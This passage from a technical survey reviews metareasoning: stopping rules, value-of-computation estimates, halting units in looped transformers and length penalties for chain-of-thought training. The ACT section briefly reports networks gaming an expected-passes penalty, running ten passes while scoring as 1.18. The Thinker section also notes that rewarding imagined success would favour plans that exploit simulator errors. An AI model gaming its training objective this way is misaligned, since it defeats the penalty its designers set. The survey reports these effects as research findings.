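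Checking the quality of the current answer can also take time, so Hansen and Zilberstein extend the method to decide when to check. In this example, a check after the first minute is useless because the program should continue whether its answer is worth $40 or $50. A check after the second minute can change the decision. Running for three minutes without checking gives an expected $41.55, so a check after two minutes is worthwhile if it costs less than $4.25.

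Once the table exists, the controller only looks up the current quality and time. Horvitz calls calculating all the values in advance the compilation of metareasoning. It works well when the profile is accurate. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, tested it on the travelling-salesman problem, finding short tours through 50 to 90 cities. Monitoring policies lost 1.8% to 3.7% of the best achievable utility, while the one-step rule with a compiled profile lost 34% to 57%.

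To compile a profile, engineers often have to solve more than a thousand problems to completion, and they have to start again if they change the algorithm. Svegliato and colleagues replaced the profile with a curve fitted to the program's progress on the current problem, and stopped the program when the curve predicted no further net gain. This reduced the loss to between 1.1% and 1.6%. Explicit metareasoning can therefore be practical when progress follows a smooth curve and the only choice is whether to stop. The Explainer in the Scientist AI design also has to choose which statements to consider, and neither a profile nor a fitted curve helps with that.

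### Learning how to estimate the value of a computation

Callaway and colleagues' method for choosing among computations, Bayesian metalevel policy search, learns part of the calculation. It uses a lower and an upper bound on the true value of a computation, both of which are easier to calculate than the value itself.

The lower bound is the one-step value, which never exceeds the true value. The upper bound comes from the value of perfect information, which is how much the system would gain if it learned the whole truth at once. By Good's theorem, no sequence of computations can have a larger expected benefit. The true value therefore lies between the two bounds, after subtracting the penalty for at least one computation.

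The upper bound can be far too high. In the tornado example, perfect information would cover every city, but a simulation concerns only one. Callaway and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, the value of perfect information about whatever the computation concerns, such as the danger to that one city. The controller estimates the value of each computation as

*w*₁ × (one-step benefit) + *w*₂ × (perfect information) + *w*₃ × (relevant perfect information) − *w*₄ × (penalty).

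The first three weights add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, and can be larger to account for later computations. The controller then applies the optimal rule from the previous section, using these estimates in place of the true values. Training tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those that give the highest reward after penalties.

The worked query from the previous section shows how this corrects the one-step rule. It concerns only one unknown, so the two kinds of perfect information are the same. Take weights of 0.9 on the one-step benefit, 0.1 on perfect information and 1 on the penalty of 0.05:

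| Lead | One-step benefit | Perfect information | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 | +0.056 |
| 1 | 0.0424 | 0.1600 | +0.004 |
| 2 | 0.0061 | 0.0554 | −0.039 |

The controller continues at leads of zero and one and stops at two, which is the optimal policy. The one-step rule stopped at one. The estimates aren't exact (the true value at a lead of one is about 0.008), but they only need to have the right sign.

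Callaway and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in a task of predicting one of two outcomes. A weighted sum of the one-step benefit, the value of perfect information and the penalty explained at least 90.8% of the variation in the true value. The value of perfect information had more weight when the penalty was low, because the system could expect to run many more computations.

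In a harder task, the system had to choose among two to five options and decide which to simulate. The learned controller scored 0.6535 on average, 99.1% of the optimal score, while the one-step rule scored 0.60. In a planning task small enough that the optimal score could be calculated, the controller reached 98.4% of it.

Callaway and colleagues tested whether metareasoning improved decisions enough to justify the time it took. In a simulated tornado emergency, the manager had 24 hours, and each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The controller took about 1 millisecond to choose the next simulation with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30. To be safe, the researchers counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, which in total used up the time of at most one simulation. The controller still made better evacuation decisions than a policy that spread the simulations evenly over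 the cities. An even spread is a weak baseline, and the comparison left out training time, which is reasonable only if the same controller is used in many emergencies.

The method has two limits that matter for a large predictor. Calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The method also assumes that the controller has an exact model of how each computation might change its beliefs. Such a model is easy to build for a weather simulation that returns "evacuate" or "don't evacuate", but not for a neural network's next line of reasoning.

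Bayesian metalevel policy search falls between explicit and amortized metareasoning. The controller still estimates the value of each computation while it answers the query, and an engineer can print out the estimates, but it weights hand-designed quantities using weights learned in training. A fully amortized controller would also do without the hand-designed quantities. Callaway and colleagues tried something close to this by training a standard neural network, through trial and error, to score each computation directly from the system's beliefs. It scored only 0.58, below the one-step rule, after more than five times as much training as their own method. That result concerns one general-purpose algorithm from 2015, and mainly shows that the hand-designed quantities greatly reduced the amount of learning needed.

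### The best program may not calculate values at all

Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality avoids the regress because it compares whole programs. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) be the average utility when a machine *M* runs a program *l* in the environments **E**. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest *V*. Any metareasoning the program does runs on the same machine and uses the same time as everything else, so *V* already reflects the time it takes, and a program that spends too long on it has a lower *V*.

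The hard part is then finding the program, because a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2<sup>67,000,000</sup> different programs. But this search happens before the program has any queries to answer, and the resulting program can be very simple.

Russell and Subramanian prove this for a machine that runs ready-made procedures, each with a known running time and average quality. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has exactly six seconds, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best program again runs only one procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. Neither program compares options while it runs, because the designer has already compared them.

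When a system's deadline is uncertain, it should run a sequence of procedures. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrived, at an unpredictable moment. Their algorithm selected from 40 neural networks, ranging from fast and inaccurate to slow and accurate, and put the selected ones in a fixed order. The machine ran them in turn until the next letter arrived, then used the best result so far. At about six letters a minute, the sequence performed about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

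These machines gain no information during a run that could help them decide whether to continue. The system in the worked query does, because the lead changes after every check. But its optimal policy is also a very short program, which runs checks until the lead is two and then stops. The program contains a counter and the number two, but not the Brier score, the penalty of 0.05 or the value of a computation, even though it is optimal for those quantities.

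In Russell and Subramanian's account, the utility function is external to the agent and defines the designer's problem. Some designs may represent it inside the agent, but this is "by no means required". Similarly, a neural network trained to maximize accuracy minus a penalty could do so without representing that objective. So if researchers search a trained controller for an estimated value of computation and find nothing, they haven't shown that training failed to optimize the controller for the value of computation.

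It can also be impossible to infer the utility from the program. Stopping at a lead of two is optimal for a designer who wants accurate probabilities, as measured by the Brier score, if the penalty is between about 0.021 and 0.054. It is also optimal for a designer who wants only correct yes-or-no answers, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, if the penalty is between about 0.023 and 0.073.

Changing the penalty is a more informative test. If an engineer lowers it to 0.01 and gives the new figure to a controller that calculates values accurately, the controller will continue to a lead of three, while a stored rule will still stop at two. But a network trained on many penalties could learn a suitable stopping point for each and adjust just as well, so the test is informative only for penalties unlike those in its training.

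## How do neural networks learn when to stop computing?

A network can learn a stopping rule the same way it learns to predict. Engineers write down a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer was, and add a term that discourages long computations. Training then follows the gradient, which means adjusting the network's weights in the direction that reduces the total. This is amortized metareasoning, and it doesn't need reinforcement learning. The resulting controller can be as small as a single artificial neuron.

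### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced the method (ACT) from which most later designs derive. ACT was built for networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. After each pass, a halting unit maps the network's internal state to a number between 0 and 1. The network stops when these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Its answer is the average of the outputs from all passes, weighted by these numbers, except that the last pass gets whatever weight is needed to bring the total to 1.

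Suppose the halting unit gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 on three passes, and the outputs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The running total exceeds 0.99 on the third pass, so the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the answer is 0.71.

The training loss is the prediction loss plus a penalty, τ(*N* + *R*), where *N* is the number of passes, *R* is the weight left for the last pass, and τ is a coefficient that an engineer sets by hand. In the example, the penalty is 3.2τ. Graves notes that without the penalty, a network tends to compute for as long as it can. *N* has no useful gradient because it changes only in whole steps, so training reduces *R* instead. This moves weight to the earlier passes until the network no longer needs the last one.

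Graves tested ACT on parity, where the network has to say whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contains an odd number of ones. A network without ACT was wrong almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. With ACT, the results depended heavily on τ, and the average error was below 5% when τ was 0.03 or less.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of passes, treating the halting unit's outputs as probabilities of stopping. Networks then learned to run many passes with almost no penalty. For example, the halting unit could output 0.98 on the first pass, just under the threshold for stopping, then zero until a high value on the tenth. The expected number of passes would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network ran ten. The network's output on the last pass had very little weight in the average, but the networks made it large enough to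 dominate.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, dropped the averaging and made stopping a matter of chance. After pass *n*, the halting unit gives a probability λ<sub>*n*</sub> of stopping now, if the network hasn't stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly pass *n* is therefore

*p*<sub>*n*</sub> = λ<sub>*n*</sub> (1 − λ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − λ<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − λ<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

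When the network answers a query, it draws at random after each pass and reports its current prediction once it stops. In training it runs all the passes up to a limit, and the loss counts every one of them:

loss = Σ *p*<sub>*n*</sub> *L*<sub>*n*</sub> + β KL(*p* ‖ *G*).

Here *L*<sub>*n*</sub> is the prediction loss if the network stops at pass *n*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a reference distribution *G*, and β is the weight on that divergence. *G* is geometric, so each pass has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one before. Trained networks can depart from *G*. When *G* had a mean of ten passes, networks trained on parity settled at about three.

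### The training loss as a metalevel reward

Banino and colleagues present the KL term as a way to encourage exploration, not as an explicit penalty on the number of passes. Expanding it shows that it does both. If *G* gives pass *n* the probability *g*(1 − *g*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, then

KL(*p* ‖ *G*) = *k* E[*N*] − *H*(*p*) + constant, where *k* = −ln(1 − *g*).

E[*N*] is the expected number of passes. *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the stopping time, which is higher when the probability is spread over many passes. Training a PonderNet therefore maximizes

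−Σ *p*<sub>*n*</sub> *L*<sub>*n*</sub> − β*k* E[*N*] + β*H*(*p*).

The first two terms have the same form as the total reward in a metalevel decision process, with a penalty of *c* = β*k* per computation. The value of *k* is about 0.11 if *G* averages ten passes and about 0.41 if it averages three.

| Metalevel decision process | Halting network |
|---|---|
| Belief *b* | Internal state after *n* passes |
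| Any available computation, or stopping | One more pass, or stopping |
| Reward *U*(*b*) for stopping, based on the system's own beliefs | −*L*<sub>*n*</sub>, based on the correct answer, and only in training |
| Penalty *c* per computation | τ in ACT, β*k* in PonderNet |
| No counterpart | Bonus for spreading out the stopping time |

Training the halting unit with correct answers avoids the problem of a biased model that Callaway and colleagues noted. But no correct answer is available when a real query arrives, so the unit has to rely on what it learned from earlier queries.

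The gradient shows what it learns. Leaving out the entropy bonus, a small increase in λ<sub>*n*</sub> changes the loss in proportion to

*L*<sub>*n*</sub> − (expected later loss + penalties for later passes).

This difference is the value of continuing, given how the network currently behaves on later passes. Training makes the network less likely to stop in a given state if the difference is positive on average across the training examples that lead to similar states, and more likely to stop if it is negative.

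This can teach a network to look more than one step ahead. In the worked query, if each pass of a network performs one check and the network at first stops as soon as it can, training compares stopping with making one more check, as the one-step rule does. It favours continuing at a tie and stopping at a lead of one. Once the network has learned to continue from a tie, the loss from continuing at a lead of one falls from 0.168 to 0.155. This is below the 0.16 loss from stopping, so the gradient there reverses to favour continuing. The network can reach the optimal policy without calculating these losses itself.

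With the entropy bonus, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of stopping equal the loss from continuing minus the loss from stopping now, divided by β, where the loss from continuing takes later bonuses into account. A perfectly trained halting unit would therefore contain an estimate of the value of computation that an engineer could read off, which the stored rules of the previous section lacked. How close real halting units come to this is an empirical question.

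The table leaves out another difference between halting networks and the theory. The controller in a metalevel decision process only chooses among fixed computations, whereas the controller in a halting network affects how good the computations become, because the probabilities *p*<sub>*n*</sub> also determine how strongly each pass is trained.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, used arithmetic problems to separate faults in the halting unit from faults in the network's computations. They trained one network with a fixed weight on each pass and used a simple rule to stop it when its top answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up. It reached 95% accuracy with 1.4 passes on average, while networks trained together with a halting unit needed at least 2.8. Fitting a new halting unit after training worked well on the first kind of network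 but brought no improvement on the second. The fault therefore lay more in the computations that joint training had produced than in the halting unit.

### Halting in current language models

A standard language model sends each token, a word or part of a word, through a fixed stack of layers. The simplest way to save computation is early exit, which needs no learned controller. As *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes it, the model makes a prediction after every layer and stops at the first layer where its highest predicted probability exceeds a threshold.

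Early exit saves little computation in recent models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an idealized rule that could compare each layer with the final one. With a loss of up to five percentage points allowed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the rule skipped 4.7% of the layers in the older Llama2-7B but only 0.1% in Qwen3-8B. The highest figure was 7.3%, in a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model.

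Looped language models are better suited to stopping early because they apply one block of layers several times, much as ACT does. Some use a router to give each token its own number of passes. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) compares a router that selects a fixed number of tokens at each depth with one that assigns each token a depth. In *T-LoopFormer* (2026), the router sets the depth once, before the first pass.

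Other looped models decide after each pass whether to stop. The best-studied is Ouro, which has 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters and runs up to four passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its training on 7.7 trillion tokens. The first stage of training uses PonderNet's loss with a uniform reference distribution, which makes *k* zero, so there is no penalty for computing. The entropy bonus is still necessary because later passes predict slightly better. Without the bonus, they would receive more weight, which would improve them further, until the model always ran all four.

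In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only its halting unit, which they call an exit gate. The gate's target probability of continuing after pass *t* is

σ(50 × (*I*<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.005)),

where *I*<sub>*t*</sub> is the amount by which pass *t* reduced the loss, or zero if it didn't, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is close to the one-step rule with a penalty of 0.005. However, *I*<sub>*t*</sub> measures the pass that has just finished, not the next one. The gate learns to continue if the last pass helped, much as Lin and colleagues' controller estimated the next improvement from the last.

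Ouro's released code saves no computation, because it runs all four passes before picking one to read the answer from. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) explain that it does this because processing a token at any depth requires the states that earlier tokens stored at that depth, and a token that stopped early would have stored none for the depths it skipped. Their method instead uses the last state that each earlier token stored, so the model can stop early in practice.

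*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026) reports a different gap between predicted and actual savings. The models had 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters and could run up to eight passes. Halting units trained on an average of the passes, as in ACT, predicted fewer than four passes per token, yet the models ran almost all eight. This happened because the usual rule stops a token only when 90% of its stopping probability has accumulated, and for most tokens more than 10% was left for the last pass. Scoring each pass separately, as PonderNet does, solved this, but only when training strongly favoured early stopping.

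Even then, computers usually process many sequences together, and a batch takes as long as its slowest token. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *RecurTrace* (2026) saves much more, but it needs a separate halting unit and threshold for each benchmark.

| Model and stopping rule | Computation used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, idealized early exit (Wei and colleagues) | 99.9% of layers | 39% on MMLU, against 41% with all layers |
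| Ouro 1.4B, gate after the second stage (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.5 of 4 passes | 66% on MMLU, against 67.4% |
| Ouro 1.4B, released gate (Popescu and colleagues) | 2.5 of 4 passes, an estimated 1.6 times faster | 82.4% on easy science questions, against 84.0% |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, reused states (Mishra and colleagues) | 2.8 of 4 passes | 62.3% over six benchmarks, against 62.1% |
| 1.7B looped model (*RecurTrace*) | 1.1 to 2.8 of 8 passes | At least as accurate as the best fixed depth on five tasks |
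| 370M looped model (Wu and colleagues) | 2.8 of 8 passes, or 4.4 in batches of 32 | Lead over a model without a halting unit falls from 0.022 to 0.001 bits per byte in batches |

Ouro can therefore realistically save about a third of its computation with little loss of accuracy. Much of this saving comes from using fewer passes on every token. The 2.6B Thinking model scores 61.8% with exactly three passes per token, so varying the number adds only half a point while using slightly less computation.

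### Value of computation or familiar difficulty?

A halting unit might learn the value of another pass, or it might only learn to recognize the kinds of input that were hard in training. The two would lead to different behavior when an input is hard but more computation doesn't help. Suppose the query is how a fair coin landed. Uncertainty is at its maximum, but the value of computation is zero. A rule that halts only when the model is confident would use every available pass. A halting unit trained on similar queries would learn to stop immediately, because none of the later passes reduced the loss.

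A rule that stops when the prediction stops changing would also handle the coin correctly. For a predictor, this rule is close to using the value of computation, which under the Brier score depends on how far the belief is expected to move. Under the logarithmic score, which is used to train language models, the expected benefit equals the expected KL divergence of the new belief from the old one, provided Skyrms's condition M holds. The KL divergence measured after each pass shows how much that pass moved the belief, which is a reasonable forecast of how much the next pass will move it.

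In experiments, this untrained rule does about as well as trained ones. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) compared stopping rules on Ouro 1.4B, using thresholds chosen to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point. A trained classifier that estimated whether the answer would change again saved an estimated 23.9% of the passes on new questions, and the KL rule saved almost exactly as much. Ouro's own gate saved 18.6%. When thresholds were chosen less cautiously, the gate saved more than the classifier, but both usually exceeded the limit on lost accuracy.

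Popescu and colleagues found similar results for two sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven. On their arithmetic networks, a gate trained directly on the improvement from each pass, as in Ouro's second stage, did worse than one trained with PonderNet's loss. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that on MMLU the second stage raised accuracy by two to three points for the same number of passes, and that the resulting gate beat a rule based on changes in the internal state by one to two points.

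Ouro's gate often barely distinguishes between tokens. Mishra and colleagues found that it stops nearly all of them after two or three passes, and that neighbouring tokens usually stop at the same depth. They attribute this to the reference distribution, which pulls each token separately towards an even spread of stopping times. Applying it only to the average over all tokens would let easy ones stop early and hard ones continue. The gate still carries some useful information. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that both Ouro and another looped model, Huginn, are more accurate on school mathematics problems with variable depth than with a fixed depth equal to the average.

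The answer also depends on where the controller gets its information. T-LoopFormer's router chooses a depth before the first pass, so it can base that choice only on the type of input. A gate inside the loop can also use the progress made so far. At best, the gate learns the average value of another pass for states like those in its training, but most of the useful signal seems to be available already from how the prediction changes between passes.

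Most of these experiments measured whether the top answer was right, but a pure predictor needs accurate probabilities. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that in Ouro and two similar models, the top choice reached its final value in the first pass for 76–89% of answer tokens. Yet 73–88% of the change in the models' probabilities came after the top choice had stopped changing. A rule that stops once the top answer is stable would cut off most of this later change.

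Further computation doesn't always improve a network's predictions. An image classifier tested in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) became increasingly overconfident in its later layers on images it got wrong, and its average loss on new images rose before the final layer. Confidence is least useful as a stopping signal in cases like these.

### Unfamiliar inputs

When conditions change, an explicit controller can recalculate the value of a computation as accurately as its model allows, while an amortized controller can only apply what it learned about similar internal states.

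A stopping rule that depends on the network's internal state sometimes works on problems harder than those in training. Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet on parity problems with up to 48 ones and minus ones and tested it on problems with 49 to 96. It was almost always right and used about five passes, nearly twice as many as on familiar lengths. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) did no better than chance on the same test. In Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic task, networks also stayed uncertain for longer on expressions harder than any in training, so a rule based on confidence would give those expressions more passes. In both cases, the internal state still reflected progress on the new inputs.

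Natural questions are less predictable. Pagadala tested the stopping rules on two benchmarks that had not been used to choose them. On one, about social situations, the trained classifier stopped early on most questions and lost 3.26 percentage points of accuracy, over three times the limit. Ouro's own gate stayed within the limit. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) argue that a threshold chosen once on a fixed set of examples is unreliable when the inputs change. Their method keeps adjusting the threshold during use and makes models 1.7 to 2.1 times faster with less than a 2% drop in performance. The theoretical guarantees in *When Do Early-Exit Networks Generalize?* (2026) provide little reassurance here because they assume training examples drawn independently from a single distribution.

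Running more passes isn't a safe fallback either. When Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro beyond the four passes it was trained for, the 1.4B model's MMLU score fell from 67.4% at four passes to 64.5% at eight. The 2.6B Thinking model's score on olympiad problems fell from 76.4% to 39.3%. These drops are consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the system updates correctly on what it computes. A network running outside its training range may not do so.

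A halting network may fail on an unfamiliar problem because it would be wrong wherever it stopped. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained networks on problems shorter than 20 digits or symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. They checked each problem to see whether any number of passes would have given the right answer. A network trained to run 20 passes could have solved 34% of the long additions if it had stopped at the best depth for each, but it solved only about 18% by always stopping at 20. A network with a learned stopping rule could have solved 45% and did solve 39%. Over half of the additions had no correct stopping point, so a better rule couldn't have helped with those.

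On a copying task, the learned stopping rule came within two percentage points of the best possible choice of depth. Yet the network using it solved only 41% of the long problems, while a network trained with randomly varied depths solved 54%, so learning when to stop doesn't ensure that the computation itself works.

### What this controller can choose

After each pass, a halting unit determines only whether the model runs another. Ouro's gate has four possible outcomes per token, which is at most two bits of information. It can't control what the model works on, call a tool or affect which queries come later.

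The choice of when to stop computing on one token can also affect other tokens. In Mishra and colleagues' version of Ouro, the depth at which one token stops determines which stored states later tokens can use. In a batch, one slow token delays the others. If the model processes a fixed number of tokens at each depth, giving one token another pass means another token doesn't get one. These effects are all limited to the same run of the model.

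The small number of options also makes ordinary gradients sufficient. With eight passes there are only eight possible stopping times, so training can calculate the loss for each and shift probability towards the better ones. In the Scientist AI design, a similar unit could use this method to learn how many sets of intermediate statements to draw, but not which statements to propose, because there are far too many possible sets to evaluate. A controller that chooses content has to try some options and learn from the results, which usually means reinforcement learning.

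## What do controllers trained by reinforcement learning learn to do?

Reinforcement learning can train a controller that has too many options to try one by one, such as all the simulations a planner might run or all the lines of reasoning a language model might write. The controller makes choices partly at random, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to more reward than usual. When the choices are internal computations, what it learns depends on how the engineer defines the reward, especially on whether the reward penalizes computation.

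### Learning which simulations to run

*Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization* (Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example. A spaceship can fire its thrusters only once and has to reach its mothership 11 time steps later, while the gravity of up to five planets bends its path. One part of the system proposes how to fire. A manager then either carries out the proposal or tests it in a simulator, and it can have more than one simulator to choose from. After a test, the system makes a new proposal based on the results so far.

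The manager's reward is −(*L* + Σ τ), where *L* measures how far the ship ends up from its target and τ is the penalty for each simulation. Hamrick and colleagues took this form of reward from the theory of metalevel decision processes. Their manager learns by trial and error when to simulate, so it never calculates the value of a simulation.

With five planets, firing immediately gave an average loss of 0.583, while always running several exact simulations reduced this to 0.068. The manager ran more simulations in harder scenes and fewer when the penalty for each simulation was higher. Its total loss, including these penalties, was typically 11% lower than the best fixed number of simulations could achieve with a learned simulator, and 15% lower with an exact one. When it also had to choose between two simulators, the manager usually picked the more reliable one, but only 9% of the versions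 trained with this choice beat the best fixed rule. Hamrick and colleagues partly blame a bonus for random behaviour, which kept the manager simulating even when the penalty was high enough that it should have fired immediately.

*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar agent with more freedom in how it plans. The agent could imagine alternative first moves, extend a single sequence of imagined moves, or branch from any state it had already imagined. Its training also penalized imagination.

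In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one bad push can make a level impossible. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, trained a network to choose which sequences of moves to simulate before each real move. The network learned to match the moves that a much longer search had chosen. It can name a move after every simulation, so training can measure its loss ℓ<sub>*m*</sub> after simulation *m* and give that simulation a reward of

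ℓ<sub>*m*−1</sub> − ℓ<sub>*m*</sub>.

These rewards add up to the total improvement, so maximizing their sum minimizes the final loss. Guez and colleagues also tried giving less weight to later improvements. At the extreme, each simulation is rewarded only for its immediate improvement, which they link to Russell and Wefald's version of the one-step rule. An intermediate weighting trained better than full weighting, even though only full weighting optimizes the true loss. One simulation's effect on a much later improvement is so hard to detect that rewarding the simulation for that improvement mostly adds noise.

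With 25 simulations per move, the network solved 84% of levels. A standard tree search solved about 30% with the same number and needed about 20 times as many to match the network. Learning what to simulate explains only part of this advantage, because a version that chose simulations at random but learned how to combine their results also did reasonably well. The number of simulations was fixed, so the network did not learn when to stop.

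*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) replaced the exact simulator with a learned one. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step it chooses a move to try and whether to return to the present position. Imaginary steps earn no reward and incur no penalty, so all the reward comes from the real game. If imagined success earned a reward, training would favour plans that look good only because the simulator is wrong. A predictor rewarded for becoming more confident, instead of more accurate, would have the same weakness. The agent solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without a simulator.

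Some networks learn to plan without using a simulator or separately choosing which computations to run. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines one that solves more levels if experimenters force it to stand still for the first few steps. During the pause, the plan that researchers can read from its internal state becomes a better predictor of its later moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that pausing helps on levels harder than those in training. The network evidently tends to move before it has finished planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains in theory why this kind of thinking can develop. Thinking changes the agent's internal state, and training favours it when the new state leads to a better action. The paper presents evidence that step-by-step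 reasoning in language models works in a similar way.

### Rewarding a chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token is a computation, because everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it. The same network does the reasoning and acts as the controller, determining token by token what to reason about and when to stop.

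De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, base their reward directly on the value of computation. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, a chain of thought *z* earns

log *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*) − γ × (number of tokens in *z*).

The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer. The last term penalizes each token by γ = 0.1, so ten extra tokens are worthwhile only if they multiply the probability of the correct answer by at least 2.7.

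De Sabbata and colleagues trained the model by expert iteration. The model writes four chains for each question, and the program discards those that score below the average for that question. The program then fine-tunes the original model on the remaining chains, and the fine-tuned model writes the next batch. They ran five rounds, on questions about science, common sense, mathematics and logic.

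Training compares the chains only with one another. The second term of the reward, log *P*(*y* | *x*), is the same for all four chains, so it has no effect on which ones training keeps. Yet the reward needs this term to compare a chain with not reasoning at all. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without reasoning. A 60-token chain raises it to 0.90, and a 100-token chain raises it to 0.98. The rewards are 0.59 − 6 = −5.41 and 0.67 − 10 = −9.33. Both are negative, so an optimal controller would answer at once. But if these are the only two chains, training keeps the shorter one and teaches the model to imitate it.

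The method shortens reasoning, but the trained models still reason for longer than the formula would justify. On questions that the original models could answer correctly without reasoning, the trained models still wrote an average of 72 tokens (at 3 billion parameters) or 89 (at 8 billion). In the example above, even raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 would justify only seven tokens.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, which fine-tunes a model on any reasoning chain that reaches the correct answer, however long. Their 3-billion-parameter model used 23% fewer tokens than STaR's and had an accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 47.4% for STaR. Their 8-billion-parameter model used 32% fewer tokens and had an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 61.9%. Both differences in accuracy are within the margin of error.

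A model can learn to use fewer tokens without learning where they help. The smaller model's chains were 50% shorter for easy questions than for hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model the figure was 36% under both methods, so it had learned to write less on everything. On exam questions from a benchmark outside the training data, the smaller model used 36% fewer tokens than STaR and scored 2.5 points higher, while the larger model used 28% fewer and scored 3.8 points lower, again with overlapping margins. Both results suggest that the larger model mainly learned a shorter style of reasoning.

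### How a length penalty sets the price

Most later work uses a simpler reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts a penalty α for each token. If a chain of length *L* leads to a correct answer with probability *S*(*L*), the expected reward is

*S*(*L*) − α*L*.

*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) shows where the best length lies if each token helps no more than the one before. The model should continue as long as the next token raises the probability of a correct answer by more than the penalty. Suppose accuracy on some kind of question is

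*S*(*L*) = 0.9 − 0.6e<sup>−*L*/1000</sup>,

so it starts at 30% and approaches 90%. With α = 0.0001, a hundred tokens have to raise accuracy by at least one percentage point. The best length is then 1,000 × ln 6, or about 1,790 tokens, and accuracy is 80%. Doubling the penalty reduces the best length to about 1,100 tokens and accuracy to 70%. This is the same calculation that Horvitz and Breese's system performed during each problem, but here training does the work in advance, and the model never needs to see the penalty.

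An engineer who knows the token budget but not the right length penalty can set the penalty through training. *LACONIC* (2026) aims to maximize reward while keeping the average response within *B* tokens. The standard method penalizes length in proportion to a multiplier, which rises when the average response is over budget and falls when it is under. *LACONIC* warns that this linear penalty can push the model towards extremely short responses, because every cut in length reduces the penalty as long as the multiplier is positive.

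*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the reward slightly with every token and reports shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy. With a discount of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns about 0.90 of the full reward. A wrong answer earns nothing however long it takes, so this kind of discount doesn't encourage a model to give up on a hopeless question, whereas a fixed penalty per token does.

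Other methods penalize tokens more on some questions than on others. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that is larger for questions the model usually gets right and smaller for those it usually gets wrong. This changes the objective, because a token takes the same computing power on any question and the accuracy term already includes the benefit of reasoning about a hard one. A smaller penalty also allows tokens that aren't worth their computing power. The penalty is smallest on questions the model always gets wrong, even when no amount of reasoning would help. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead varies the penalty within a chain, according to what kind of step the model is taking and whether it is repeating itself, which comes closer to penalizing wasted computation.

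### Whether to think at all, and when to plan

A model can also learn to choose between reasoning and answering immediately. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reward a response with

*R* + δ × (1 if the model skips thinking, otherwise 0),

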